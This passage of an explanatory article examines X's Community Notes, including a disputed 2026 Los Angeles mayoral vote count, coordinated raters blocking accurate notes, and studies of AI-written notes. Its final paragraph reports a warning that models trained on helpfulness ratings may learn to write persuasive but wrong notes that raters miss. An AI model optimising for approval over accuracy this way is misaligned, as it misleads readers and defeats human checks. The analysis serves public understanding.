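An accurate note may not appear if raters are divided over it. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that changing vote totals on the Associated Press (AP) website proved that officials had rigged the count against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The AP, California's governor and law enforcement disputed this. According to DiResta, both people and AI programs submitted notes, but none qualified to be shown. The scoring formula is meant to work this way, since it can't distinguish a biased note from an accurate one that one side dislikes. Organised raters can exploit this. Laprevotte cites simulations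 in which a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could keep helpful notes they targeted from appearing.

An inaccurate note can also succeed if it sounds neutral and cites respectable sources. Older evidence on how often this happens is reassuring. In a study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes before AI writers existed, on a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who criticised a note called it incorrect about equally often whether an AI or a person had written it (24% and 23%). Raters preferred the AI notes for their sources and neutral language, which a rater can judge without checking the facts.

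Before X launched AI writers, Li, De and colleagues (2025) warned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a proposal co-written by X staff, that programs trained to maximise helpfulness ratings might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes. X has since trained one of its Grok models on which notes people found helpful, and trained others to predict which notes raters will reject. This training should remove errors that raters notice, but it does not discourage errors that raters miss, and it further trains the models to write the kind of note in which raters would miss them.
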